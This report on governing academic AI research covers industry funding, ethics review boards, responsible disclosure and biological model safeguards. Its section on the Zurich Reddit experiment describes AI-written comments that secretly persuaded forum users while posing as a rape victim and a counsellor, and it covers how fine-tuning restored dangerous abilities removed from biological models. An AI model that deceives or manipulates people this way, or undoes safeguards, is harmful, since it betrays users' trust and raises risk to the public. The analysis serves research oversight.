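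In a pooled fund, several companies contribute money and an independent board awards the grants, so the companies can't select friendly researchers. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the harm done by exhaust fumes, has worked this way since 1980 with money from carmakers and the US government. Britain's Alignment Project does something similar with OpenAI's contribution. Pooling gives no protection if the companies can stop paying after a bad year, so they should commit the money for several years in advance.

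The strictest response is to ban company funding. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that disclosure only reports a problem and that universities should sharply reduce their ties to technology companies. Bans have precedents. Harvard's school of public health and the Johns Hopkins medical school still have policies on tobacco research money, according to Drilled. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam has stopped taking new money from groups that aren't aligned with the Paris climate treaty. But bans restrict academics as well as companies. Many professors and the American Association of University Professors opposed the tobacco bans, according to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*.

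A general ban on AI companies' money would be hard to justify because much of the work it funds, such as developing better safeguards, is useful whoever pays for it. Callender said that he and O'Connor wanted transparency, not a break with industry, and mentioned the University of California, where researchers can accept tobacco money only after a special review. Universities could review AI money the same way and ban it outright only in the worst case, when a company pays academics to judge whether its own product is safe.

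## Whether review boards catch AI harms before research begins

Reviewing a project's sponsor does not show whether the project could hurt anyone. Review boards are supposed to find that out before the work starts. In 1974, Congress made them a condition of federal funding for research on people, two years after the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for decades. Because of this history, boards look for harm that researchers might do to participants, but many of the worst dangers of AI threaten other people.

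### How an American board works

American boards follow the Common Rule, a regulation that about twenty federal agencies share. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), issued by the US health department, a board needs at least five members. They must include a scientist, someone whose main concerns aren't scientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. A study of how patients respond to a chatbot's medical advice would go through these steps:

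1. The researchers describe what they will do with the participants, what they will tell them and how they will protect the data.
2. Someone, usually in the board's office, decides whether the Common Rule applies and whether the study is exempt.
3. If the study is of a listed type and no riskier than daily life, one experienced member can approve it or ask for changes. Only the full board can reject it.
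4. Other studies go to a meeting, where a majority of those present must approve. They have to find that the risks to participants are as small as sound design allows, and reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. They also check that the researchers choose participants fairly and get their informed consent, though a board can waive consent in some cases.
5. During the study, the researchers report changes and unexpected problems. The board looks at riskier studies again at least once a year.

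A review board can reject a study or suspend it later, which gives it more power than most of the newer bodies that look at harm to society.

### AI research that never reaches a board

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Many universities extend it to all their research on people, but a company that pays for its own experiments can usually ignore it. Bosch and colleagues observed that companies seldom have review boards, and named Microsoft Research as an exception.

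A joint project between a company and a university can go without ethics review. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that 689,003 users saw, without telling them, to learn whether moods are contagious. Cornell researchers helped design the study and write it up, but the university decided that its board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

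The definition of a human subject excludes much more AI research. A human subject is a living person whom researchers study through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information they use. Someone who trains a model to find flaws in banking software does neither, so no board has to review the project, however dangerous the model is. Public posts and photographs generally don't count as private, and research that uses publicly available information is exempt anyway. Anonymous surveys are also exempt, as are brief, harmless experiments on adults who have agreed to take part. This last exemption doesn't cover experiments that deceive participants, unless they agreed in advance to being misled.

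Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study of research that used data from Reddit, a discussion website. Only 13.9 percent of the papers mentioned a review board or something similar. The figure shows that boards rarely see this work, but it doesn't measure how often researchers break the rules, because many of the other papers probably didn't need approval.

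### Harm to people outside the experiment

Even when a board reviews an AI project, section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule excludes most of the danger to the public from what it may consider. A board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, but it counts the importance of that knowledge in the study's favour. If researchers proposed a method for detecting lies from people's voices, for example, the board would count the value of the discovery but disregard how a police state might use it.

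In 2017 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford reported that software could tell a gay man from a straight one in 81 percent of pairs, using a single photograph of each from a dating site. Stanford's review board had approved the study. The men in the photographs faced little extra risk because their pictures were already online. Gay men in countries that punish homosexuality had the most to fear, but they weren't subjects of the research.

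One good argument for the restriction is that a board allowed to weigh effects on public policy could block a study of immigration or policing because its members disliked the likely result. Board members who know how to write a consent form also have no special skill at forecasting what a technology will do in ten years.

A federal advisory committee noted in HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that review boards commonly consider risks to people who aren't research subjects, although the regulations barely mention them. That might help the family of someone who takes part in a chatbot study, but it is unlikely to help a stranger who falls victim, a year after publication, to a scam that the research made more effective.

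### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In November 2024, a research team began posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. The forum, which has almost 4 million members, bans AI-generated comments, and the team did not tell members or the volunteer moderators what it was doing. Its accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

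*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the study, describes how software chose posts that didn't require knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the first, the models were given only the post. In the second, another model was first used to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's style. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, selected one through a knockout tournament judged by an AI, and usually posted it after about 15 minutes. One of the researchers checked every comment for harmful content.

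Comments based on a personal profile earned deltas 18 percent of the time, those based on the post alone 17 percent, and those in the forum's style 9 percent. The rate for human users was about 3 percent. Profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. It also didn't randomly assign posts to human and AI writers, and a delta doesn't show that someone's opinion stayed changed.

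On April 26, 2025, the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The team's instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

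### What the university could enforce

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a researcher at the University of Zurich had submitted the plan to the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences a year earlier, in April 2024. It was one of four studies submitted and the only one that used AI bots. The ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

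The team knowingly broke the forum's rule on AI comments. It argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. In its summary, the team wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but left out the committee's advice.

The university told 404 Media that its committee's assessments were recommendations and "not legally binding". This follows from Swiss law. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) explains that the law requires approval from a cantonal commission only for research on diseases or on the structure and functioning of the human body. Studies of how healthy people think generally don't need this approval. The policy recognises that people can be harmed when researchers deceive them or study them without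 their knowledge. But it leaves the project leader responsible for arranging a review, and often this happens only because a funder or publisher wants one.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to the reply they posted, the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but blocking publication was outside the university's purview. In the same reply, the university described the risks as minimal and the insights as important. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced "formal legal demands", and the university said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The researchers also apologised.

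The university later said the researchers alone were responsible for the experiment because the lead researcher had started it after leaving in September 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling of users, said her office didn't know whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Between the review in April and the first comments in November, nobody at the university seems to have checked whether the team was following the advice.

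### What changed in Zurich, and what a stronger board might have done

The committee promised a stricter review process and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. The rules it has published since then only partly reflect these promises. University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), from September of that year, allows deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no other method would work, and requires researchers to tell participants afterwards. Researchers should get a real company's permission before using its name in a deceptive advertisement, but the document has no similar rule about getting permission from a forum's moderators. Under University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the person responsible for a study still decides whether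 to apply for review.

An American board with jurisdiction would have had more power. Writing to someone counts as interaction under the Common Rule, so the people who posted on the forum would have been human subjects, and the deception would have ruled out the exemption for harmless experiments. The board could have rejected the study, but it could also have waived consent if it considered the risk minimal, as the university still did after the scandal.

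In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst described what a committee should have asked. It should have checked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether the question could be answered scientifically in another way, and whether the answer was worth the lack of consent. It should also have asked whether participants would learn of the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher asks a school's administration before studying its pupils. But she admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI pretending to be a trauma therapist.

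There were other ways to study persuasion. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, and Hackenburg and colleagues later measured AI persuasion in people who had agreed to take part. The Zurich team reasonably replied that paid volunteers may behave differently because they know someone is watching. That supports running a field experiment, but it doesn't explain why the team couldn't ask the moderators first.

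### Stanford's review of risks to society

Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review to cover what its ordinary review board leaves out. It began in 2020 with applications for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants write a short statement about what their project could do to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say how they will reduce those risks. The institute first selects proposals on merit. Professors from several disciplines then read the statements and, if they aren't satisfied, discuss changes with the applicants. The institute releases the money only when the review is complete.

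Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported on the first year in the journal *PNAS* in 2021. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small grants. It asked 10 of those 35 teams for further discussion and eventually cleared every project. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, dual use and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to repeat the process, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be from 37 to 77 percent.

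Stanford has since extended the review to other funding programmes. The early results are encouraging, but they rely on researchers' own reports and have no comparison group, and people who have just received a grant have little reason to criticise the process. The panel also has little leverage once the grant has been paid. Projects funded by companies do not have to go through the review, so it can miss those whose results a sponsor is most eager to use.

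### Germany's local committees

This kind of review is much more widespread in Germany, though it has less power there. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked universities and institutes to set up local committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. More than 100 institutions have since created a committee or named a contact person, and a joint committee supports them.

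The committees deal with research whose results others could directly misuse to do serious harm to human life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. A researcher who sees such a risk asks for an opinion, and the committee may suggest a safer design, tighter control of the data or, in the worst case, dropping the project. The opinion is usually only advice, but the German Research Foundation expects grant applicants to address such risks and to attach the local committee's opinion if the risk is substantial. Applicants could therefore lose a grant because of a bad opinion.

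These committees cover AI in principle, and an American case shows the kind of risk they could be good at reviewing. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, reported that they had taken an AI model designed to avoid toxic drugs and made it look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers admitted that they had never thought about this danger until they received an invitation to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. A local committee would have had a specific misuse to discuss and a specific remedy, such as restricting access to the model.

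The word "directly" makes the committees less useful for general AI research. A cheaper way to train language models helps both doctors and fraudsters, and any harm would depend on what many other people did later. Its inventor could truthfully tell the committee that nobody could directly misuse it. The committees also depend on researchers to come forward, and researchers who don't notice a danger won't do so.

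### American rules on dual-use research

The United States has had binding rules on dual-use research for years, but only in biology. Under the government's policy of May 2024, researchers with federal funding had to report whether work on certain pathogens and toxins could, for example, make a disease spread more easily. A committee at their institution would check their answer and draw up a plan to limit the risk, which the funding agency had to approve. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal money.

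The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous until a new policy was ready. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. In the meantime, universities had to prepare for rules that the government had said it would change.

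Neither document does much about AI. The 2024 policy encouraged but didn't require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The executive order defines dangerous research by what scientists do to infectious agents and toxins. A laboratory would therefore need federal approval to make a virus more contagious, but might not need anyone's approval to train a model to explain how to do it. Some of the same committees could review both kinds of work. They already have biologists who can judge whether a model's instructions would work, but they would also need people who understand the model.

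### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference tried a lighter method, requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and found that some authors named specific consequences and the people who would suffer them, while others were vague. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from all accepted papers, also found large differences in how willing authors were to discuss harm as well as benefits. They concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives.

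The conference dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and added a checklist on which authors say whether they have discussed negative effects on society. They may answer that they haven't or that the question doesn't apply, with a reason. Volunteer ethics reviewers examine papers that other reviewers flag, and the organisers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. A checklist takes less effort to answer honestly than an essay, but is also easier to answer without thinking. A bigger weakness of both methods is that authors answer after they have finished the research and often after they have put the paper online, so the conference can decide only whether to publish it.

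| Body | What it asks | When | Whether it can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institutional review board | Are the risks to participants small and reasonable, and have they consented? | Before the study, and yearly for riskier ones | Yes, where the Common Rule applies |
| Zurich's faculty ethics committee | Does the treatment of participants meet minimum ethical standards? | Before the study, if the researcher applies | No, though a funder or journal may insist on its approval |
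| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | What could the project do to society, and how will the team reduce the risk? | After the funder picks a proposal, before it pays | It can hold up the grant but not work that others fund |
| German local committees | Could others directly misuse the results to do serious harm? | When a researcher asks | Usually not, though its opinion can affect a grant |
| US dual-use review, 2024 policy | Could work on listed pathogens or toxins make them more dangerous? | Before and during federally funded work | Yes, because the agency can withhold money |
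| NeurIPS | Does the paper discuss possible harm to society? | After the research | No, but the organisers can reject the paper |

### Delay

Researchers often complain that boards are slow. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025) states that the committee meets about every two months and that applications are due two weeks before each meeting. Someone who just misses a deadline could wait more than two months for the committee to consider their application, long enough for a company to replace the model they wanted to test.

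*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much ethics review hinders research. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Participants rated how much various obstacles had affected their research with people, from 0 for no impact to 4 for high impact. Complying with ethics rules averaged only 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of money. However, one interviewee said that waiting for approval could break a project's continuity, and seeking approval may account for some of the lack of time.

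Technical researchers rated the burden of ethics compliance at 1.6, while those who study AI's social effects rated it at 0.67. The second group does research with people far more often, so part of the burden may come from not knowing how the process works. Bo and colleagues suggest better guidance for newcomers, which would have fewer drawbacks than weakening the rules. Their sample overrepresented people who attend a particular AI safety conference, and few participants worked in companies.

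### Academic freedom

Some critics object to review on principle. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger has argued that American review boards amount to a licensing system, in which scholars need permission to ask questions and publish the answers. The argument has some force when a board delays a historian who wants to interview a retired politician, and the 2018 version of the Common Rule exempted oral history. It is much weaker in a case like Zurich's, because academic freedom doesn't include a right to experiment on strangers without their knowledge.

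The objection is stronger against reviews of risks to society, which judge what others might do with an idea. If a panel at a public university could ban a line of AI research because it might help authoritarian governments, its members' politics would matter a great deal. Stanford's design reduces this danger because the panel controls access to only one source of funding, and the researcher can look for another. The German committees reduce it further because they only give advice. As a result, neither can stop a determined researcher, so a university that wants a veto should probably limit it to severe and specific dangers, such as a model trained to design pathogens.

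### Whether review burdens safety research more than company work

University researchers who study whether a chatbot harms people face stricter rules than the company that may be causing the harm. A team that wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it needs a review board's approval, consent forms and a plan for participants who become distressed. The company that owns the chatbot can change its personality for millions of users overnight and measure how much longer they stay online.

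The survey by Bo and colleagues didn't compare the two burdens, but their interviews suggest that a review board can help safety researchers as well as hinder them. People at companies and nonprofits said that the lack of formal ethics review made it harder to do research with people, especially when the risks were high. A policy manager at one nonprofit got around this by paying for student fellowships, so that the work could take place at universities with proper oversight.

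Cost also seems to discourage this research more than boards do. One interviewee put the cost of a planned neuroscience study of people using AI at $300,000 and abandoned it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Most technical safety work, such as attacking a model's safeguards or studying its internal calculations, involves no human subjects and so does not need board review.

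Universities could reduce the imbalance by reviewing studies for nonprofits that have no board, since the Common Rule already lets an institution rely on an outside board. Governments could reduce it by requiring everyone who does research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for the research, as Maryland has since 2002. In 2014, the Maryland law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook's experiment on users' moods had broken the state's law. A similar national law would give a company's users the same protection as a university's volunteers, but the boards would still have to disregard what the company did with the results.

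## When a dangerous finding should be published

Approval before a study begins can't settle what to do with a result nobody expected. For example, the researchers who used a drug-discovery model to design poisons in 2022 then had to decide how much to publish. Scientists who find a flaw in a chatbot face a similar decision, except that keeping quiet can also injure people.

### Openness and restraint

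Scientists normally publish what they find, and they have more reason to when they find a danger, because other researchers can then check the finding, users can protect themselves, and regulators can act. Secrecy mostly protects the company that built the faulty system, which keeps its customers and avoids questions about why it released the product. Attackers may discover the flaw anyway, leaving only the public unaware of it.

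The case for restraint starts from the idea of an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. An accurate warning can therefore still do damage. Some knowledge also helps attackers more than defenders. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, give as one reason that failure matters far less in misuse than in honest use. A biological weapon that doesn't work does its maker little harm, while a vaccine that doesn't work can lead to many deaths.

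Advocates of restraint add that a university that waits can still publish later, but it can't undo publication. This is a good reason to wait a day but a weaker reason to wait a year, because any injuries a product causes during the delay are also irreversible.

Most findings about AI are safe to publish. Whether to publish the rest depends mainly on how soon someone can fix the problem, who already knows about it, and how much detail a warning must include to be useful.

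Bostrom's categories of information hazard help in deciding how much detail to publish. According to *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known. A warning to patients that a certain kind of chatbot safeguard doesn't work is unavoidably an idea hazard, but it can leave out the exact wording that defeats the safeguard, which is a data hazard.

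### Weighing delay against misuse

In a simple model of the trade-off, *h* is the harm per day that a warning would prevent, *m* is the extra misuse per day that publication would cause, and *d* is the number of days until a fix. Waiting for the fix allows *h* × *d* of preventable harm, and publishing everything immediately causes *m* × *d* of extra misuse. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice injures six people a day, and a warning would reach half of them in time, so *h* is 3. The company needs 30 days to fix it. The phrasing that produces the bad advice also gets the chatbot to explain poisons, and publishing that phrasing would cause one extra poisoning every two days.

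Suppose a laboratory finds a way to restore dangerous abilities that the makers of a biological design tool had removed. People have already downloaded the tool, so nobody can repair every copy. The best available fix is for companies that make DNA to screen orders better, which would take 200 days. Publishing the method would add a one-in-a-million chance per day of an attack that kills a million people, or one expected death per day. Waiting would also cause harm, say one expected death every ten days, because officials who haven't heard about the finding would go on trusting a safeguard that doesn't work.

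| Invented figures | Chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Days until a fix (*d*) | 30 | 200 |
| Harm per day that a warning would prevent (*h*) | 3 injuries | 0.1 expected deaths |
| Extra misuse per day after full publication (*m*) | 0.5 injuries | 1 expected death |
| Cost of waiting for the fix | 90 injuries | 20 expected deaths |
| Cost of publishing everything now | 15 injuries | 200 expected deaths |

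The answers differ because the chatbot is already hurting people who could protect themselves if they knew about the harm, while reading about a design tool would help hardly anyone protect themselves from a pathogen.

The second answer could reverse, in favor of publishing, if attackers already knew most of the method. If publication then added only a fiftieth as much risk, it would lead to 4 expected deaths, compared with 20 from waiting.

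In this model *d* multiplies both harms, so a faster fix makes the choice less important without changing the answer. In practice, attackers need time to read a paper and use it. If that takes them ten days and the company can repair its chatbot in a week, publishing everything on the first day adds no misuse. Publication can also speed up the fix. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues reported that disclosing a software flaw made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

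In both cases, the best option is to make only part of the finding public. The hospital can tell patients today that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses and withhold the phrasing until the company has fixed the chatbot, which avoids most of the 90 injuries and nearly all of the 15. The laboratory can tell governments and DNA companies how the method works, and tell the public only that the safeguard is unreliable. But outsiders can't easily check a warning that lacks details, and a company can more easily deny it.

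The model also depends on accurate inputs. If the added chance of an attack were one in ten million per day instead of one in a million, the expected harm from publishing and from waiting would be equal. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so for the worst dangers the model can help identify which facts matter but can't replace judgement.

### Telling the company first

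Computer security researchers have a standard way of splitting a finding, called coordinated disclosure:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The company confirms the flaw and says how long a repair will take.
3. The two sides settle on a publication date. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, normally allows 90 days.
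4. The researcher publishes on that date, even if the company has done nothing.

The deadline is essential, because without one the company could keep the researcher quiet just by never finishing the repair.

This procedure suits AI systems less well than ordinary software. Developers can't always correct a model's behaviour as they would a faulty line of code, and the same trick may work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to tell all of them. The 34-author proposal that Longpre and Appel presented in 2025 was meant to address these problems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends much the same arrangement, with a standard report form, rules of engagement for testers, a safe harbour for testers who follow the rules, and centres that distribute reports. A developer could subscribe to every report about its own model, and a government agency to every report that affects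 cybersecurity.

Systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents still work badly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to decide what was urgent. Many AI researchers didn't know the reporting channels existed, and some simply used social media to post ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

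Longpre and colleagues built a shared form for reporting AI flaws after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. Users can keep the finished report to themselves or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. The form doesn't accept reports involving images of child sexual abuse, because possessing the evidence can be a crime, and it directs users to the proper authorities instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the system. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report to many recipients also creates more places from which it could leak.

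Security researchers customarily give a company time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. This custom, called coordinated disclosure, suits flaws that do harm only when an attacker exploits them. A hospital that waited 90 days to tell its patients about a chatbot that recommends lethal doses would be misapplying the custom, because the chatbot can harm them without an attacker.

### Releasing a model in stages

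The dangerous finding may be a model itself, if its makers discover that it can do harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The lack of strong evidence doesn't settle who was right, because the caution could have either prevented misuse or been unnecessary.

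A more recent case gives better evidence of what a delay can achieve. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excels at finding software flaws, to about 50 partners so that they could repair their systems before others got similar tools. Anthropic said these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it then gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026), a risk researcher at North Carolina State University and two colleagues apply the lesson to biology, arguing that a pause matters only if people use it to fix something.

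Biological risks take longer to fix than software flaws. A White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme, focused on cybersecurity, that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. In a paper, Trump and colleagues say 30 days is useful for software but a poor guide to whether biological defenses are ready, since assessing one model's risks can take months. They would end a delay when defenders have finished a specific task, such as updating the screening of DNA orders, rather than on a fixed date. They would also have developers state in advance which ability would trigger a delay, and publish what changed during it. Otherwise, they warn, a pause can become "a moat" or "a liability shield" for the company.

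Universities have a direct interest in who gets early access. The partners in Anthropic's programme had large security teams and close ties to the company, but expertise in biology is spread across universities, hospitals and public health laboratories. A similar programme for biology that chose its partners the same way would leave out many of the people best able to spot a danger.

### The viruses that Evo 2 never saw

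In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, California, publicly released the weights, code and training data for Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA and can design new sequences. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) explains that the team left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. The genomes of many such viruses were already public, but the institute wanted to keep the model from becoming good at working with them.

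Brian Hie, one of the lead scientists, told The New York Times (2026) that "we just wanted to be extra careful". Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the precaution commendable because such teams "don't get any guidance from anywhere". The institute still publishes ambitious work. In August 2026 its researchers reported in *Science* that an Evo model had designed working viruses that infect only bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people, but the paper also showed everyone that this kind of design is possible, an idea hazard that leaving out training data cannot remove.

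The precaution had already been tested by a group that included Hanke, Black and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor who had advised the Arc team on safety. They gave a mid-sized version of Evo 2 further training on public genomes of human viruses. The retrained model became slightly better at predicting the genomes of viruses it hadn't seen, but the improvement wasn't clearly greater than in a control version trained on viruses that infect bacteria. They also tested whether the retrained model could identify mutations that help a virus evade the immune system. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

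The exclusion of viral data was therefore partly reversible, but reversing it gave an attacker little beyond what better tools already offered. Black and colleagues didn't test whether the retrained model could design viruses, which is the greater worry. They redacted some of their methods and share their code only on request. They also pointed out that keeping viral data from such models may hold back useful work, such as designing vaccines.

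Their study couldn't measure how much the exclusion had achieved, because nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 on data that included the viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using a different family of models, which learn from proteins. They trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. Larger models generally predict the effects of mutations better. Without the viral data, the larger models made only about 36 percent of the usual gain on viral proteins, but 99 percent on others. Leaving out the data therefore weakened the models mainly on viral proteins, as intended, and the effect was greater in larger models.

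Further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Recovery cost more in larger models, so the safeguard might be harder to undo in much bigger ones.

The AI Security Institute recognised that the conclusion of its paper *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) might be an information hazard. It published anyway, because the result shows that safeguards other than data filtering are needed, but it withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the further training. This was a sensible compromise. The paper notes that developers have sometimes justified releasing a model openly by saying that they had filtered its data. Without the published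 result, regulators would have been left relying on that reassurance. Withholding the code will slow down a skilled reader who wants to repeat the training, but will probably not stop them.

### Controlling the data instead

If anyone with the right data can restore a model's missing abilities, controlling access to the data may work better than filtering it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of access. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level, which carries no restrictions. The highest level covers data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Scientists would use the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which they bring their own software. They could take out results once someone had checked them, but not the data.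 Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way.

The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when quick sharing saves lives. They concede that their levels assume that experimental data on what viruses do teaches a model more dangerous skills than genetic sequences alone. If models can learn the same skills from sequences, the levels will need revising.

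The protein experiments offer some support for data controls, since the models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict that family well. This support isn't fully independent, because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on the protein experiments, the Evo 2 test and the proposal for access levels.

### When the possible victim is the AI

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that could suffer. If a laboratory built such a system and published the design, others could make many copies and mistreat them. Butlin and Lappas don't think any existing system is likely to be conscious, but they want research organisations to commit publicly to five principles before one is.

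Under the fourth principle, organisations should have a transparent protocol for sharing knowledge. They should inform the public, other researchers and the authorities, but only as far as this doesn't help irresponsible people build conscious systems that might suffer or do harm. A team that believed it had built a conscious system should generally show the full technical details only to vetted experts and authorities. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on such research. Butlin and Lappas disagree, partly because companies might create a conscious system by accident, and a better understanding of consciousness could help them avoid this.

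They doubt that anyone can accurately estimate these harms and benefits. The model of delay and misuse is even less useful here than for pathogens, because nobody knows whether the harm it would measure is possible. Writing the protocol in advance would still be useful, since a team that has just made a sensational discovery would find it hard to decide calmly how much of it to reveal.

### How a sponsor's veto can bring in the export rules

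American policy favours openness. President Reagan set it out in *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive better known as NSDD-189. The government feared that the Soviet bloc was getting military technology from American universities, but a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that universities and open publication were a minor source of the leaks.

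The US directive NSDD-189 covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Those results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The government may not restrict how researchers do or report unclassified work unless a statute allows it. The directive limits the government and doesn't oblige anyone to publish, so a university can still withhold a dangerous detail or sign a restrictive contract with a company.

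Such a contract can make research subject to US export controls, which the professor who signs it may not expect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive technology and software. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish. A sponsor's usual short review for patents and its own confidential information doesn't remove the exemption. But guidance from the University of California warns that research stops being "fundamental" if the sponsor's review will also consider whether to withhold the results. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* also counts unofficial promises as restrictions, along with a general demand to hold a paper back "pending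 review".

Depending on the technology, the country and the recipient, a laboratory that loses this protection may need a government licence to send technology abroad, or even to share it with a foreign student in the same room. An AI laboratory with students from a dozen countries could take weeks just to find out whether it needs one. A company's veto can therefore make it harder for a team's members to discuss a danger with each other, as well as stop them from warning the public.

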